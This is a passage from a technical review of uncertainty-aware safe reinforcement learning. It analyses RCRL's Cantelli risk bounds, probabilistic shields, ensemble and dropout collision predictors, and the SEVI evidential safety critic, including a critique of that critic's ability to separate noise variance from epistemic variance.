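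The exact variance of xy has one more term, Var(x)Var(y). This term is negligible when the agent moves deliberately towards the danger, but not when both steps are slips that the agent has never observed. If a slip has parameter 1 and has never happened, the standard deviation of its probability is nearly as large as the mean, however many other outcomes the agent has recorded. For two such slips in a row, the delta method underestimates the standard deviation of the risk by 13 to 18 percent. The error is largest early in learning and shrinks as the agent observes the slips more often.

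Using mean probabilities is also the averaging that Moldovan and Abbeel objected to, but it makes little difference over two steps. For an agent that stays twice in a cell with one unsafe neighbour, under a uniform prior over five outcomes, the approximate mean risk is 0.24 and the exact mean is 0.233. Over many steps, the two means could differ as much as they did for the pit with the ramp.

### The rule and its three priors

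For each action, RCRL combines the approximate mean μ and standard deviation σ into the Cantelli bound from the previous section, μ + σ√(C/(1 − C)), and allows the action if the bound is at most the tolerance. The agent then chooses among the allowed actions, favouring those with higher expected returns, which it learns from experience using Q-learning. If no action passes, the agent enters what Mitta and colleagues call "safety mode" and takes the action with the lowest mean risk, regardless of σ.

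Mitta and colleagues tested three priors on a grid where each action has five possible outcomes. All three priors give each unintended outcome a parameter of 1. The flat prior also gives the intended outcome 1, the weak prior gives it 12, and the accurate prior gives it 96. An action succeeds 96 percent of the time and slips in each of the other directions 1 percent of the time, so the accurate prior has the correct means. The next table shows the resulting beliefs about the one-step risk when one of the unintended outcomes is unsafe.

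| | Flat prior | Weak prior | Accurate prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about the one-step risk | Beta(1, 4) | Beta(1, 15) | Beta(1, 99) |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.0625 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation | 0.163 | 0.059 | 0.0099 |
| Cantelli bound at C = 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Exact 90% quantile | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.023 |

For one-step risks, the agent could use the exact quantile instead of the looser bound. For longer horizons, it could draw sets of transition probabilities from its Dirichlet beliefs, calculate the risk for each set, and take the quantile of those risks.

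RCRL lowers the confidence level C(n) from a starting value below 1 towards 0 as the number of visits n to the current state grows. The margin above the mean is three standard deviations at C = 0.9 and one at C = 0.5. As C approaches 0, the margin disappears and the agent compares only the mean with the tolerance. Mitta and colleagues chose this because the agent may need to try actions it is less sure about in order to find a good policy.

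Because n counts visits to the state, the requirement also relaxes for actions the agent has never tried there. For example, with the flat prior and a tolerance of 0.33, an untried action has a bound of 0.69 at C = 0.9, so the agent refuses it. Once C(n) falls below about 0.39, the agent allows the same action without having learned anything new about it. Trying an action already narrows the belief and lowers the bound, so the falling C(n) matters most for untried actions. This may be a reasonable way to force exploration, but the agent then takes a risk based on how often it has visited the state, without evidence about the action.

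### Results on the bridge

The main test is BridgeCross, a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to cross a narrow passage between unsafe cells to reach the goal. It can see two steps ahead and calculates risk over two steps. An episode ends at the goal, in an unsafe cell, or after 400 steps. One version of the task has five actions (four directions and "stay"), and the other adds the four diagonals. The baseline is Q-learning with a penalty for failures. The table gives averages over ten runs, and the totals exclude episodes that ran out of time.

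| Prior and tolerance | Episodes | Crossings, 5 actions | Failures, 5 actions | Crossings, 9 actions | Failures, 9 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 299.1 | 173.4 |
| Flat, 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 348.9 | 523.2 |
| Weak, 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 444.7 | 38.9 |
| Weak, 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 17.6 | 14.5 |
| Accurate, 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 391.7 | 15.4 |
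| Accurate, 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 430.0 | 2.2 |
| Q-learning with penalty | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 | 367.9 | 1,119.2 |

With five actions, Q-learning failed in 66 percent of episodes. It almost never crossed the bridge in the first 500 episodes, and after 1,500 it had found a nearly optimal policy in only about half of the runs. RCRL found a nearly optimal policy within 150 to 300 episodes in every run, except with the flat prior and the tolerance of 0.01. Mitta and colleagues suggest that the Q-learning agent kept ending its episodes in unsafe cells before it could reach the bridge. Restricting risky actions therefore seems to have sped up learning as well as reduced failures, because episodes lasted long enough for the agent to explore the rest of the grid.

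### Why the flat prior left the agent standing still

With the flat prior, the stricter tolerance made the agent less safe. With five actions, it failed in 11 percent of episodes at a tolerance of 0.33 and in 28 percent at 0.01. At 0.01, it crossed the bridge fewer than 30 times in the first 500 episodes. Visit counts from one run show that the agent spent far more time in one cell than in any other, repeatedly choosing "stay".

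For example, in a cell with one unsafe neighbour, the flat prior gives every action a mean risk of 1/5 over the next step. This exceeds the tolerance, so the agent is in safety mode, where it picks the action with the lowest mean risk. All five actions are tied, so it picks one at random. If it picks "stay" and remains in place, the mean risk of staying falls to 1/6, while the other four actions are still at 1/5. The agent therefore stays again, and the estimate falls to 1/7, then 1/8, and so on.

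The agent may keep staying even after a failure. After ten uneventful stays, one slip into the unsafe cell raises the mean risk of staying to 2/16, or 0.125, which is still below 0.2, so the agent will stay again when it returns in a later episode. Staying is also unsafe, because the agent slips once in 25 steps on average, and with one unsafe neighbour a quarter of those slips end in failure. Moving away from the danger would be much better over a whole episode, but the agent never collects evidence of this.

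A similar trap appears in newer work that uses intervals in place of a mean and a variance. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate transition probabilities while the agent explores and use them to update a shield, a filter that blocks actions with too high an estimated risk. Their cautious version assumes the worst probabilities within each interval. In a simulated task where one aircraft has to avoid another, the agent found an imperfect route early and flew it often. This narrowed the intervals along that route and made it look relatively safe, so the shield later kept the agent on it even where a safer alternative might have existed.

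Brorholt and colleagues deal with this by choosing a random action 5 percent of the time from all the actions, including those the shield blocks. This gives the agent data about actions it would otherwise never try, but leaves some steps unprotected. They also tested an optimistic shield that assumes the best probabilities in each interval, so the agent can explore until it has evidence that an action is dangerous. Neither approach suits a robot whose first failure would destroy it.

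### Why the more accurate prior failed more often

At a tolerance of 0.01 with five actions, the agent with the accurate prior failed 14.4 times in 500 episodes, and the agent with the weak prior failed 0.5 times. Mitta and colleagues explain that the accurate prior correctly assigns a low risk to cells beside the danger, so the agent enters them more often. In their visit counts, the agent with the accurate prior often used a cell next to an unsafe one, while the agent with the weak prior went one column further before turning up towards the bridge.

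In the two-step example above, the agent moves next to an unsafe cell and then retreats. The accurate prior gives a mean risk of 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0096, just within the tolerance, so the agent allows the move once C(n) is close to zero, or earlier if safe attempts have lowered the estimate. The weak prior gives 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.047, nearly five times the tolerance, so the agent refuses the move at every confidence level. It would need dozens of safe retreats from the middle cell to change its belief, but it can't observe any without entering that cell.

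The weak prior therefore protected the agent because its mean was about six times too high. An agent with a single estimate of 0.0625 and no variance would also have refused, so the protection didn't depend on the width of the belief. The 14.4 failures, or 2.9 percent of episodes, don't violate the tolerance, because it limits the risk over two steps rather than over an episode of up to 400 steps.

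A designer who wants fewer failures can lower the tolerance and keep the accurate prior. At a tolerance of 0.0033, the agent failed 1.1 times and crossed the bridge 421.3 times, compared with 384.6 crossings for the weak prior at 0.01. It also learned faster than in any other setting. An accurate prior with a strict tolerance is a better way to make the agent cautious than a pessimistic prior, at least where the designer knows the slip rate well enough to write an accurate one.

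The weak prior's advantage was fragile. With nine actions, its failures rose to 14.5, it crossed the bridge only 17.6 times, and about 468 of the 500 episodes ran out of time. Mitta and colleagues suggest that the tolerance was too low, and a rough calculation supports this. With diagonal moves, a cell beside a straight edge of unsafe cells has three unsafe neighbours, and the weak prior gives each slip a mean probability of 1/20. Two cells from the edge, even the safest action therefore has a mean two-step risk of about (3/20)² = 0.0225, above the tolerance of 0.01. With five actions, the same calculation gives (1/16)² = 0.0039, below the tolerance. With nine actions, the agent probably entered safety mode wherever it could see the edge, and so ran the same risk of repeating one action as under the flat prior.

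### Pacman and the length of the look-ahead

Mitta and colleagues also tested RCRL on a small version of Pacman with about 4,000 states. The agent has to eat two pieces of food before a ghost catches it. The ghost moves towards the agent 90 percent of the time and randomly otherwise. They used the flat prior and a tolerance of 0.33, and stopped training when the overall success rate passed 75 percent, or after 1,500 episodes.

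| Look-ahead | Episodes | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 311 | 234 | 77 |
| 3 steps | 275 | 207 | 68 |
| Q-learning with penalty | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |

The gap to Q-learning is large, but the comparison between the two look-aheads is weak. The results come from only one agent per setting. The stopping rule also fixes the final failure rate at just under 25 percent for any agent that reaches the target, so only the number of episodes can differ. Mitta and colleagues add that the longer look-ahead may have acted like a lower tolerance. It raises every risk estimate, which makes the agent refuse more actions whether or not it detects dangers earlier.

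A lookahead of two or three steps can also be far too short. Brorholt and colleagues built a task in which the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk of slipping at each step, then follows its choice for 100 steps. The final policy had a 40.1 percent chance of an unsafe episode when the shield looked ahead 6 to 75 steps, and zero chance when it looked ahead 100 steps or more. RCRL can't look ahead that far because it calculates risk only as far as the agent can see.

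### How much the variance contributes

Unlike Q-learning, RCRL has prior knowledge about movement, observes nearby dangers, plans a few steps ahead, blocks actions and adds a margin for uncertainty. Any of the first four could explain most of the improvement. The experiments don't include an otherwise identical agent with C fixed at 0, which would isolate the margin's effect by comparing only the mean risk with the tolerance.

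An earlier method from the same research line makes this doubt more serious. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) also used a bridge on a 20 by 20 grid and kept the same kind of counts, but calculated risk from the estimated transition probabilities with no variance term. The grid was more slippery, with the agent moving at random in 15 percent of steps. The agent never entered an unsafe cell in 500 episodes, whereas without the safety check it did so in 36.5 percent of episodes. In a Pacman game with more than 80,000 states, the check reduced the failure rate from 52.7 to 10.8 percent.

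This earlier method is cautious because it assumes that the agent will take the most dangerous action at every later step, where RCRL assumes the safest. It also shortens the look-ahead as visits to a state accumulate. Hasanbeig and colleagues chose the risk threshold and the viewing distance to suit the grid, which an agent in an unknown environment could not do. The two sets of results therefore can't be used to rank the methods, but they do show that an agent can cross a slippery bridge without failures and without any measure of its own uncertainty.

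*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the spread. It compares a shield built from observed transition frequencies with shields that use intervals around those frequencies and guard against the worst probabilities in them. The ends of each interval are quantiles of Beta distributions. The experiments used three simulated environments, each in two versions. With small or moderate numbers of samples, the frequency shield often missed the required safety level. The interval shields met it but had lower returns, which improved as the data grew. Each result averages three training runs, and safety was measured with only 15 evaluation episodes.

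If an action has been tried ten times without a failure, its observed failure rate is 0, so the frequency shield treats it as perfectly safe. The intervals allow for a much higher failure probability because all of them must be correct together. Suppose the model has 1,000 unknown probabilities and the designer wants 95 percent confidence in the whole set. Each interval may then be wrong with probability 0.00005, and after ten attempts without a failure its upper end is 0.65. The agent needs 101 such attempts to bring the upper end below 0.1. In one of the Pacman versions, the intervals from small samples were too wide for any shield to meet the safety requirement.

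These shields don't solve the problem of collecting the first data. Before the agent started learning its task, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times in a simulator, where failures did no harm.

Brorholt and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem when they compared single estimates with intervals during exploration. In a task where the agent has to get round a predator, the agent with single estimates almost never left the area around its starting point, while the agents with intervals found the goal. Different priors probably explain the disagreement between the two papers. Brorholt and colleagues start their single estimates with the equivalent of nine imaginary observations of every possible next state, including the dangerous ones. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues start their frequencies with none, so a failure that hasn't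 yet happened has an estimated probability of zero. A single estimate can therefore be much too cautious or much too bold when data are scarce, depending on its prior. Brorholt and colleagues left testing other priors for later work, so their comparison doesn't isolate the value of the intervals.

Caution about unknown probabilities can also reduce reward. In a task with checkpoints near a gravity well, an agent with Brorholt and colleagues' cautious shield received an average reward of 8.3 and was unsafe in 3.9 percent of episodes. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent received 19.9 and was unsafe in 4.5 percent of episodes. Without a shield, it received 30.4 and was unsafe in 99.2 percent.

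### A guarantee that needs unsafe exploration

Mitta and colleagues prove that RCRL's estimates are correct in the long run. The error in the estimated risk, divided by the estimated standard deviation, approaches a standard normal distribution. So the estimated risk converges on the true risk, and the estimated standard deviation eventually has the right size. The proof requires the agent to take every reachable action infinitely often.

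The convergence theorem assumes that the agent keeps trying every action, which RCRL is designed to prevent. If the agent keeps refusing an action, that action's count stops growing and the theorem no longer applies to it. The agent that repeated "stay" never tried the other four actions in that cell, so its beliefs about them never changed from the prior. Convergence is most plausible for the actions the agent takes freely, where the estimates matter less. Q-learning's guarantee of finding the best policy depends on the same assumption, so it fails too.

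The theorem also applies only in the limit of unlimited data, so it doesn't establish how often the true risk exceeds the bound after five or fifty attempts, when the bound's accuracy matters most for a robot. Mitta and colleagues accept part of this difficulty and argue that an agent with any safety guarantee may be unable to explore its whole environment. A more useful guarantee for such an agent would cover the actions it allows, given the amount of data it has.

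### A Beta belief reduced to its mean

The driving system in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* is much simpler because it never calculates the spread of its beliefs about safety. Its robot car tries to find out whether another driver is aggressive or conservative, for example by starting to change lanes and watching whether the other car slows down. An exploration bonus rewards actions that are likely to reveal the driver's type. The system multiplies this bonus by the mean of its Beta belief that the action is safe, so if that mean is 1 percent, the action gets 1 percent of the usual bonus.

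This discourages dangerous experiments but doesn't forbid them, since the car may still take the action for its ordinary reward. The system also has a proof that its policy stays close to the best possible one, but the proof allows for an overall bonus that is larger by a factor of one over the smallest safe probability in the table. That probability starts at about 1 percent, so the factor is about 100, which restores the full bonus for actions that nobody has demonstrated. The experiments used a tuned bonus instead.

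The tests covered three traffic situations where exploring was safe and three where it was dangerous, with 200 simulated runs of each. A near miss meant the cars would collide within one second if they kept their current speeds. In the dangerous situations, the system had significantly fewer near misses with the safety estimates than without them. Without them, the near-miss rate at the intersection exceeded 0.35, a figure from an older study of everyday traffic. In the safe situations, every policy had a near-miss rate below 0.02, and the car still explored actively.

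Although this table stores only the mean, you can still tell how much evidence is behind each entry. Every entry starts from the same prior and demonstrations add only to the safe count, so each mean corresponds to exactly one number of demonstrations. The weakness is that the system treats the driver's choices as evidence of safety. The driver was one of the experimenters, who drove the robot car with instructions to be careful. A manoeuvre that this driver avoided for convenience looks just as dangerous as one that would cause a crash, and a manoeuvre that led to a near miss in a demonstration would still count as safe.

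The table also needs coarse categories to stay small. It divides each car's distance from the possible collision point into three ranges, and the middle one runs from 5 to 20 metres. A demonstration at 19 metres therefore counts fully as evidence about what happens at 6 metres but doesn't count as evidence about 21 metres.

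## Neural networks that report risk and their own uncertainty

A robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so a separate count for every state and action would stay at zero or one. Coarse categories like those in the driving table make counting possible, but they treat different situations as the same. A neural network can instead learn a smooth function from images, positions and actions to a failure probability, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar states.

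An ordinary neural network outputs a single estimate of risk, without indicating how uncertain that estimate is. It may output 0.05 both for an image that resembles thousands in its training data and for one unlike any of them. To get a probability distribution over the risk, designers either measure how much several versions of the network disagree or train a single network to output the distribution's parameters.

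### Disagreement between networks

An early example of the first approach is *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), in which Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues taught a small quadrotor and a model car to avoid obstacles. Their network takes a low-resolution camera image and a planned sequence of controls, and predicts the probability of a collision in the next one to two seconds.

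Kahn and colleagues get different versions of the network by bootstrapping. For each one, they draw a new dataset from the robot's records with replacement, so some records appear several times and others not at all. Each network starts from its own random weights and trains on its own dataset. The networks should agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce. They also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Dropout normally runs only during training, to prevent overfitting, but Kahn and colleagues also leave it on when the robot acts and run each network several times.

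Kahn and colleagues used 50 networks in simulation but only five on the real robots, which had to react quickly. A standard deviation from five independent values is typically wrong by about a third. They also used dropout, partly because it adds more variation with little extra computation.

### Why the scale matters

The last step of such a network is the sigmoid function, L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), which converts a logit into a probability. Kahn and colleagues measure the disagreement before this step. If f is the logit, their cautious estimate of the collision probability is

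L(mean of f + λ · standard deviation of f),

where the designer chooses λ. Suppose five networks output the logits −9, −7, −6, −5 and −3. The mean is −6 and the standard deviation is 2. The next table compares four ways of turning these outputs into a risk.

| Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid of the mean logit | 0.0025 |
| Mean of the five probabilities | 0.012 |
| Mean plus two standard deviations of the probabilities | 0.048 |
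| Sigmoid of the mean logit plus two standard deviations | 0.12 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the agent would allow the action under the third calculation and refuse it under the fourth. The results differ because the sigmoid is almost flat near 0 and 1. Two of the networks have considerably different logits, −9 and −7, but their probabilities differ by less than 0.001. Kahn and colleagues therefore warn that a standard deviation taken after the sigmoid can hide the uncertainty when the network predicts that an action is safe.

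The logit scale also fits the quantile rule, because the sigmoid preserves order and so turns quantiles of the logit into quantiles of the probability. If the belief about the logit is normal, λ = 1.28 gives the 90 percent quantile of the belief about p, and λ = 2 gives the 97.7 percent quantile. The sigmoid of the mean logit is then the median of the belief about p, not its mean. If the logit has mean −6 and standard deviation 2, the median of p is 0.0025 but its mean is about 0.014. An agent that uses the first row of the table therefore underestimates even the average risk by a factor of nearly six.

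Cautious estimates on this scale are very sensitive to errors in the standard deviation. If the true standard deviation is 2 and the estimate is off by a third, the result in the last row could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.34. The logit scale also magnifies differences between tiny probabilities, so a disagreement between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 is about as large as one between 10 and 50 percent. This is harmless in Kahn and colleagues' formula, where the final risk stays tiny, but it can matter for a method that limits the spread of the logit separately.

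Kahn and colleagues multiply the estimate by the square of the robot's speed and add the result to the cost of the planned movement, rather than using the estimate to refuse actions. In the example, raising the estimate from 0.0025 to 0.12 makes the collision cost about 48 times higher, so the robot would have to fly about seven times slower to keep that cost the same. An uncertain robot therefore moves slowly, so its collisions are gentle and it can learn from them.

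In tests with a real quadrotor and a single obstacle, the version with λ = 2 had substantially fewer collisions during training than the version with λ = 0, especially at high speed, but took longer to approach the target speed. With the car, λ = 1 reduced crashes above 0.6 metres per second by 13 percent, and both versions finished almost 70 percent of their runs without a collision. The car result is weak evidence because it comes from only two training runs per setting. In simulation, replacing the standard deviation with a constant gave a worse trade-off between safety and speed.

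In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) extended the method to moving obstacles such as pedestrians. They ran five networks 20 times each with dropout, which took 32 milliseconds per decision. Their cost function adds the variance of the predicted probabilities, so it has the flattening problem. With their final weights of 200 for the variance and 25 for the mean, the five networks in the example would have the same cost as a risk known with certainty to be only 0.014.

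When Lütjens and colleagues added sensor noise or hid the obstacle's position or velocity, the uncertainty rose, and the agent had fewer collisions than one that ignored uncertainty. But when they trained the agent with cooperative obstacles and tested it with uncooperative ones, the uncertainty barely rose, so the networks can agree even after a change that matters for safety. They suggest that the networks may not have detected that this behaviour was new, or that dropout underestimates uncertainty.

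### The evidential critic in SEVI

SEVI, the method that Shithil and Liu tested on USB insertion, obtains both the risk and its uncertainty from one run of its safety critic. The critic's training target comes from SQRL's Bellman equation, with a discount of 0.99. A slowly updated copy of the critic predicts the next step's risk for this equation. SEVI clips the target, which always lies between 0 and 1, to between 0.01 and 0.99, then converts it to a logit, z, between about −4.6 and 4.6.

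Clipping keeps the logits finite, but it also keeps every training target at or above 1 percent, so the critic can't learn to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000. Averaging logits instead of probabilities also lowers the risk estimate when failures are rare. If an action produces a target of 0.99 in 10 percent of attempts and 0.01 in the rest, the average target is 0.108, but the average logit is about −3.7, which corresponds to a risk of 0.025. SEVI's risk estimate is therefore closer to a score than to a probability, and the designer has to choose its threshold by testing.

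The critic treats z as a noisy measurement. Its model, taken from *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), has three parts:

z ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

μ ~ Normal(m, σ²/ν)

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β).

Here μ is the unknown mean of the target and σ² is the unknown variance of the noise around it. The inverse-gamma distribution covers positive numbers, so it suits a variance. Together, the last two lines form a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution, which is a belief about μ and σ². For each state and action, the network outputs its four parameters m, ν, α and β. The best guess for μ is m, and ν acts like the number of observations behind that guess. If α is greater than 1, then

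risk = L(m)

expected noise variance = β/(α − 1)

epistemic variance = β/(ν(α − 1)).

For example, the outputs m = −3, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 4 give a risk of 0.047, an expected noise variance of 2 and an epistemic variance of 0.5. Such networks are called evidential because their outputs are meant to measure the evidence behind a prediction.

To train the critic, SEVI averages over all possible values of μ and σ². The resulting distribution of z is a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails. The loss for each step is

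−log St(z; m, β(1 + ν)/(να), 2α) + λ|z − m|(2ν + α),

where St is the Student-t density with location m, squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να) and 2α degrees of freedom. The first term rewards the critic for giving high probability to the observed target. The second, the regulariser, penalises a critic that claims a lot of evidence but predicts badly. SEVI trains two such critics and uses the higher risk and the higher epistemic variance of the two.

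SEVI's gate switches control to the recovery policy when either the risk or the epistemic variance reaches its threshold. Shithil and Liu chose the thresholds for each task using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. For USB insertion, the thresholds are 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for variance. Moving both thresholds up or down by 20 percent changed the final success rate by less than 9 percent on every task.

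The recovery policy learns from demonstrations in advance, because learning to recover by trial and error would mean experimenting close to failure. In the demonstrations, a person steers the robot away from near-failures, 150 times for each simulated task and 200 times for the USB task. The policy learns to choose actions with a low predicted risk while staying close to what the person did. The ordinary policy regains control once its proposed actions pass the gate.

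The gate doesn't check the recovery policy's own actions. The recovery policy's training reward also comes from the critic's risk estimate, without the epistemic variance. If the critic underestimates a danger, the gate may fail to intervene and the recovery policy may also steer towards it.

### Prediction and online learning

Shithil and Liu compared the critic with a single-estimate critic trained with SQRL's objective, a dropout critic run ten times and an ensemble of five separately trained critics. They tested the critics on the real USB task and two simulated tasks, pulling the middle block from a stack and fitting a nut onto a peg. For the shifted tests, they changed details such as camera angles, object positions and cables. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe runs detected and the share of safe runs passed. Random guessing scores 0.5.

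| Test | Single estimate | Dropout | Ensemble | SEVI | Unsafe runs SEVI detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, familiar | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 92% |
| Block, shifted | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 73% |
| Nut, familiar | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 66% |
| Nut, shifted | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 48% |
| USB, familiar | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 82% |
| USB, shifted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 57% |

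SEVI had the highest balanced accuracy in every test, but it missed more than half of the unsafe runs in the shifted nut task and 43 percent in the shifted USB task. Dropout detected 55 percent of the unsafe nut runs but passed only 54 percent of the safe ones, compared with 83 percent for SEVI. When SEVI used only its risk estimate, its balanced accuracy was about the same as the single-estimate critic's, so its advantage in these tests came from the uncertainty output.

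SEVI was also the best calibrated of the three methods that measure uncertainty. On the USB task, its average gap between predicted confidence and observed accuracy was 0.07 in familiar conditions and 0.09 in shifted ones. The gaps were 0.29 and 0.13 for dropout, and 0.38 and 0.30 for the ensemble. SEVI's small gaps suggest that averaging logits did little harm on this task, but they don't show that the epistemic variance is the right size. Calibration compares only predicted probabilities with outcomes, and the same probability can come with many variances.

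The USB critic took 2.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.4 for a single estimate, 4.2 for dropout and 8.2 for the ensemble. The USB robot acts only ten times a second, so even the ensemble uses less than a tenth of the available time. Shithil and Liu present low latency as a major advantage of SEVI, but the time saved would matter more with a faster robot, a larger network or a planner that checks hundreds of actions before each move.

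In the online experiments, the robot learned each task while the safety system was running. The table gives the success rate of the final policy and the average number of unsafe events per training run.

| Method | Block | Nut | USB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety system | 67%, 270 events | 52%, 450 events | 71%, 56 events |
| Penalty for violations | 71%, 281 events | 55%, 410 events | 70%, 37 events |
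| Single-estimate critic with recovery | 75%, 220 events | 61%, 358 events | 68%, 35 events |
| SEVI | 81%, 154 events | 67%, 310 events | 83%, 15 events |

SEVI had 57 percent fewer unsafe events than the single-estimate critic on the USB task, 30 percent fewer on the block task and 13 percent fewer on the nut task. Both methods used the same recovery policy, so the improvement came from the critic and the gate. The USB figures average three training sessions of three hours each. With risk as the only trigger, SEVI had 32 unsafe events on the USB task, close to the single-estimate critic's 35.

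The online experiments show that SEVI's uncertainty output was useful for deciding when to intervene. They didn't include the dropout or ensemble critics, so they don't show that it was more useful than the disagreement between five networks would have been. Shithil and Liu also say that SEVI can't guarantee zero violations, and that early in training the robot may switch back and forth between its two policies near a failure.

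### Four outputs from three parameters

Kahn and colleagues had already warned that a network trained to output its own variance may not output a high variance for unfamiliar inputs, because it trains only on familiar ones. They argued that this variance measures the noise in the data. The evidential model is supposed to avoid this problem by separating the noise variance from the epistemic variance, but its likelihood can't separate the two.

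To see why, suppose first that σ² is known. The target z differs from μ by noise with variance σ², and μ differs from m with variance σ²/ν. The two variances add up, so

z ~ Normal(m, σ²(1 + 1/ν)).

Since σ² has an Inverse-Gamma(α, β) distribution, multiplying it by 1 + 1/ν gives an Inverse-Gamma(α, c) distribution, where

c = β(1 + 1/ν).

The distribution of z therefore depends only on m, α and c. It is a Student-t distribution with location m, squared scale c/α and 2α degrees of freedom. Any change in ν leaves it exactly the same if β changes to cν/(1 + ν). Substituting this into the two variances gives

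expected noise variance = c/(α − 1) · ν/(1 + ν)

epistemic variance = c/(α − 1) · 1/(1 + ν).

The likelihood can determine their sum, c/(α − 1), but it contains no information about ν, which sets how much of that sum counts as epistemic. The four sets of outputs in the next table all have α = 3 and c = 2, and they fit any data equally well. The last column compares the epistemic variance with SEVI's USB threshold of 0.45.

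| ν | β | Noise variance | Epistemic variance | Uncertainty check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | refuse |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | allow |
| 19 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | allow |

The evidential loss scores each target separately, as if each had its own μ, so it never uses the information in repeated measurements of the same μ. The two Beta beliefs at the start differ only in their predictions about repeated attempts, so a network that output both parameters of a Beta distribution directly and trained on single yes/no results would have the same problem.

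The likelihood does limit the epistemic variance, which can't exceed the total variance. If the total is below 0.45, SEVI's uncertainty check passes whatever the value of ν. Otherwise, the result depends on how the rest of the training process sets ν.

### What determines the split in practice

The regulariser depends on ν, but it doesn't measure the amount of data. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) shows that training can always lower the loss by reducing ν and adjusting β to keep c constant, because the likelihood stays the same while the penalty falls. If training continued this way to the limit, ν would reach zero and the network would treat all the variance as epistemic, however much data it had.

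Real training stops before then. Meinert and colleagues tracked the parameters of 50 networks as they trained on points from a simple curve with added noise. The regulariser pushes ν down faster where the prediction error is larger, and the errors in the first few rounds of training largely determined its final value. The epistemic variance therefore roughly reflects where the network was slow to fit the data. This is often where data are scarce, which explains why the method can give sensible results. But the network can also fit poorly because the outcomes are noisy. In another experiment, with more noise on one side of the curve than the other, the epistemic estimate included part of the noise. The networks in the first experiment also underestimated the noise, giving a standard deviation of at most about 0.7 when the true value was 3 everywhere.

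In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) extended the criticism to many evidential methods. As a reference, they trained an ordinary network on 100 freshly drawn datasets and measured how much its predictions varied. The evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from this reference, especially where there were no training data. When they trained the same evidential network 40 times on the same 1,000 points, changing only the initial weights, the parameters varied widely between runs.

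A common regulariser, which pulls every belief towards a fixed distribution, reduced this variation but didn't bring the uncertainty close to the reference. Jürgens and colleagues explain that it sets an "uncertainty budget" for the training data, and that the size of this budget depends on the regulariser's weight. SEVI uses a different regulariser, so this result doesn't directly apply to it, but the problem of the missing parameter does.

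Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found that the epistemic uncertainty of evidential classifiers stayed almost constant as the training data grew, even though accuracy improved. They also derived the belief that a common group of these methods learns in the limit of unlimited data. For a yes/no outcome with a uniform prior and a regulariser weight of 0.01, it is Beta(1 + 100p, 1 + 100(1 − p)), where p is the true probability. An action with a failure probability of 0.05 therefore gets the belief Beta(6, 96), the same as if the uniform prior had been updated on 100 trials. The regulariser weight sets that number, so collecting more data doesn't increase it.

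### SEVI's coverage test and attempts at repair

Shithil and Liu tested whether the uncertainty of SEVI's critic depends on the amount of training data. They collected 200 runs in which the USB robot got stuck between two ports, then trained critics on 10, 50 and 100 percent of them, three times each. On 50 further runs from the same region, the critics' epistemic variance fell consistently as the training data increased, unlike that of Shen and colleagues' classifiers.

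Meinert and colleagues' explanation also predicts this result. With more data, the critic fits the region better, so its errors shrink and the total variance falls. Its epistemic variance can then fall even if ν carries no information about the number of runs. All the runs in the test ended in the same kind of failure, so the outcomes probably had little randomness that could be confused with missing data.

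A better test would use an action that the robot has tried thousands of times but whose result is still random. For the earlier action with a 10 percent failure rate, the target logits have a variance of about 7.6 however many times the robot tries it. If the critic learns this total variance correctly, ν has to exceed about 16 to bring the epistemic variance below 0.45. But the regulariser pushes ν down because individual predictions keep missing their targets. The gate could therefore keep blocking a well-understood action as if it were unfamiliar.

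Several authors have tried to repair the method or have defended a limited use of it. Wang (2026), in *Theoretical Study on the Evidential Learning-based Variational Autoencoder*, makes ν unique by choosing the value that keeps the belief closest to a fixed prior. The paper studies a different kind of network, but its result is relevant to safety critics. The ratio of epistemic to noise variance becomes a fixed function of m, α, c and the prior, which makes the answer consistent but, as Wang points out, adds no new information. The ratio also rises with c, so if a critic used this rule, noisier targets alone would increase the share of variance counted as epistemic.

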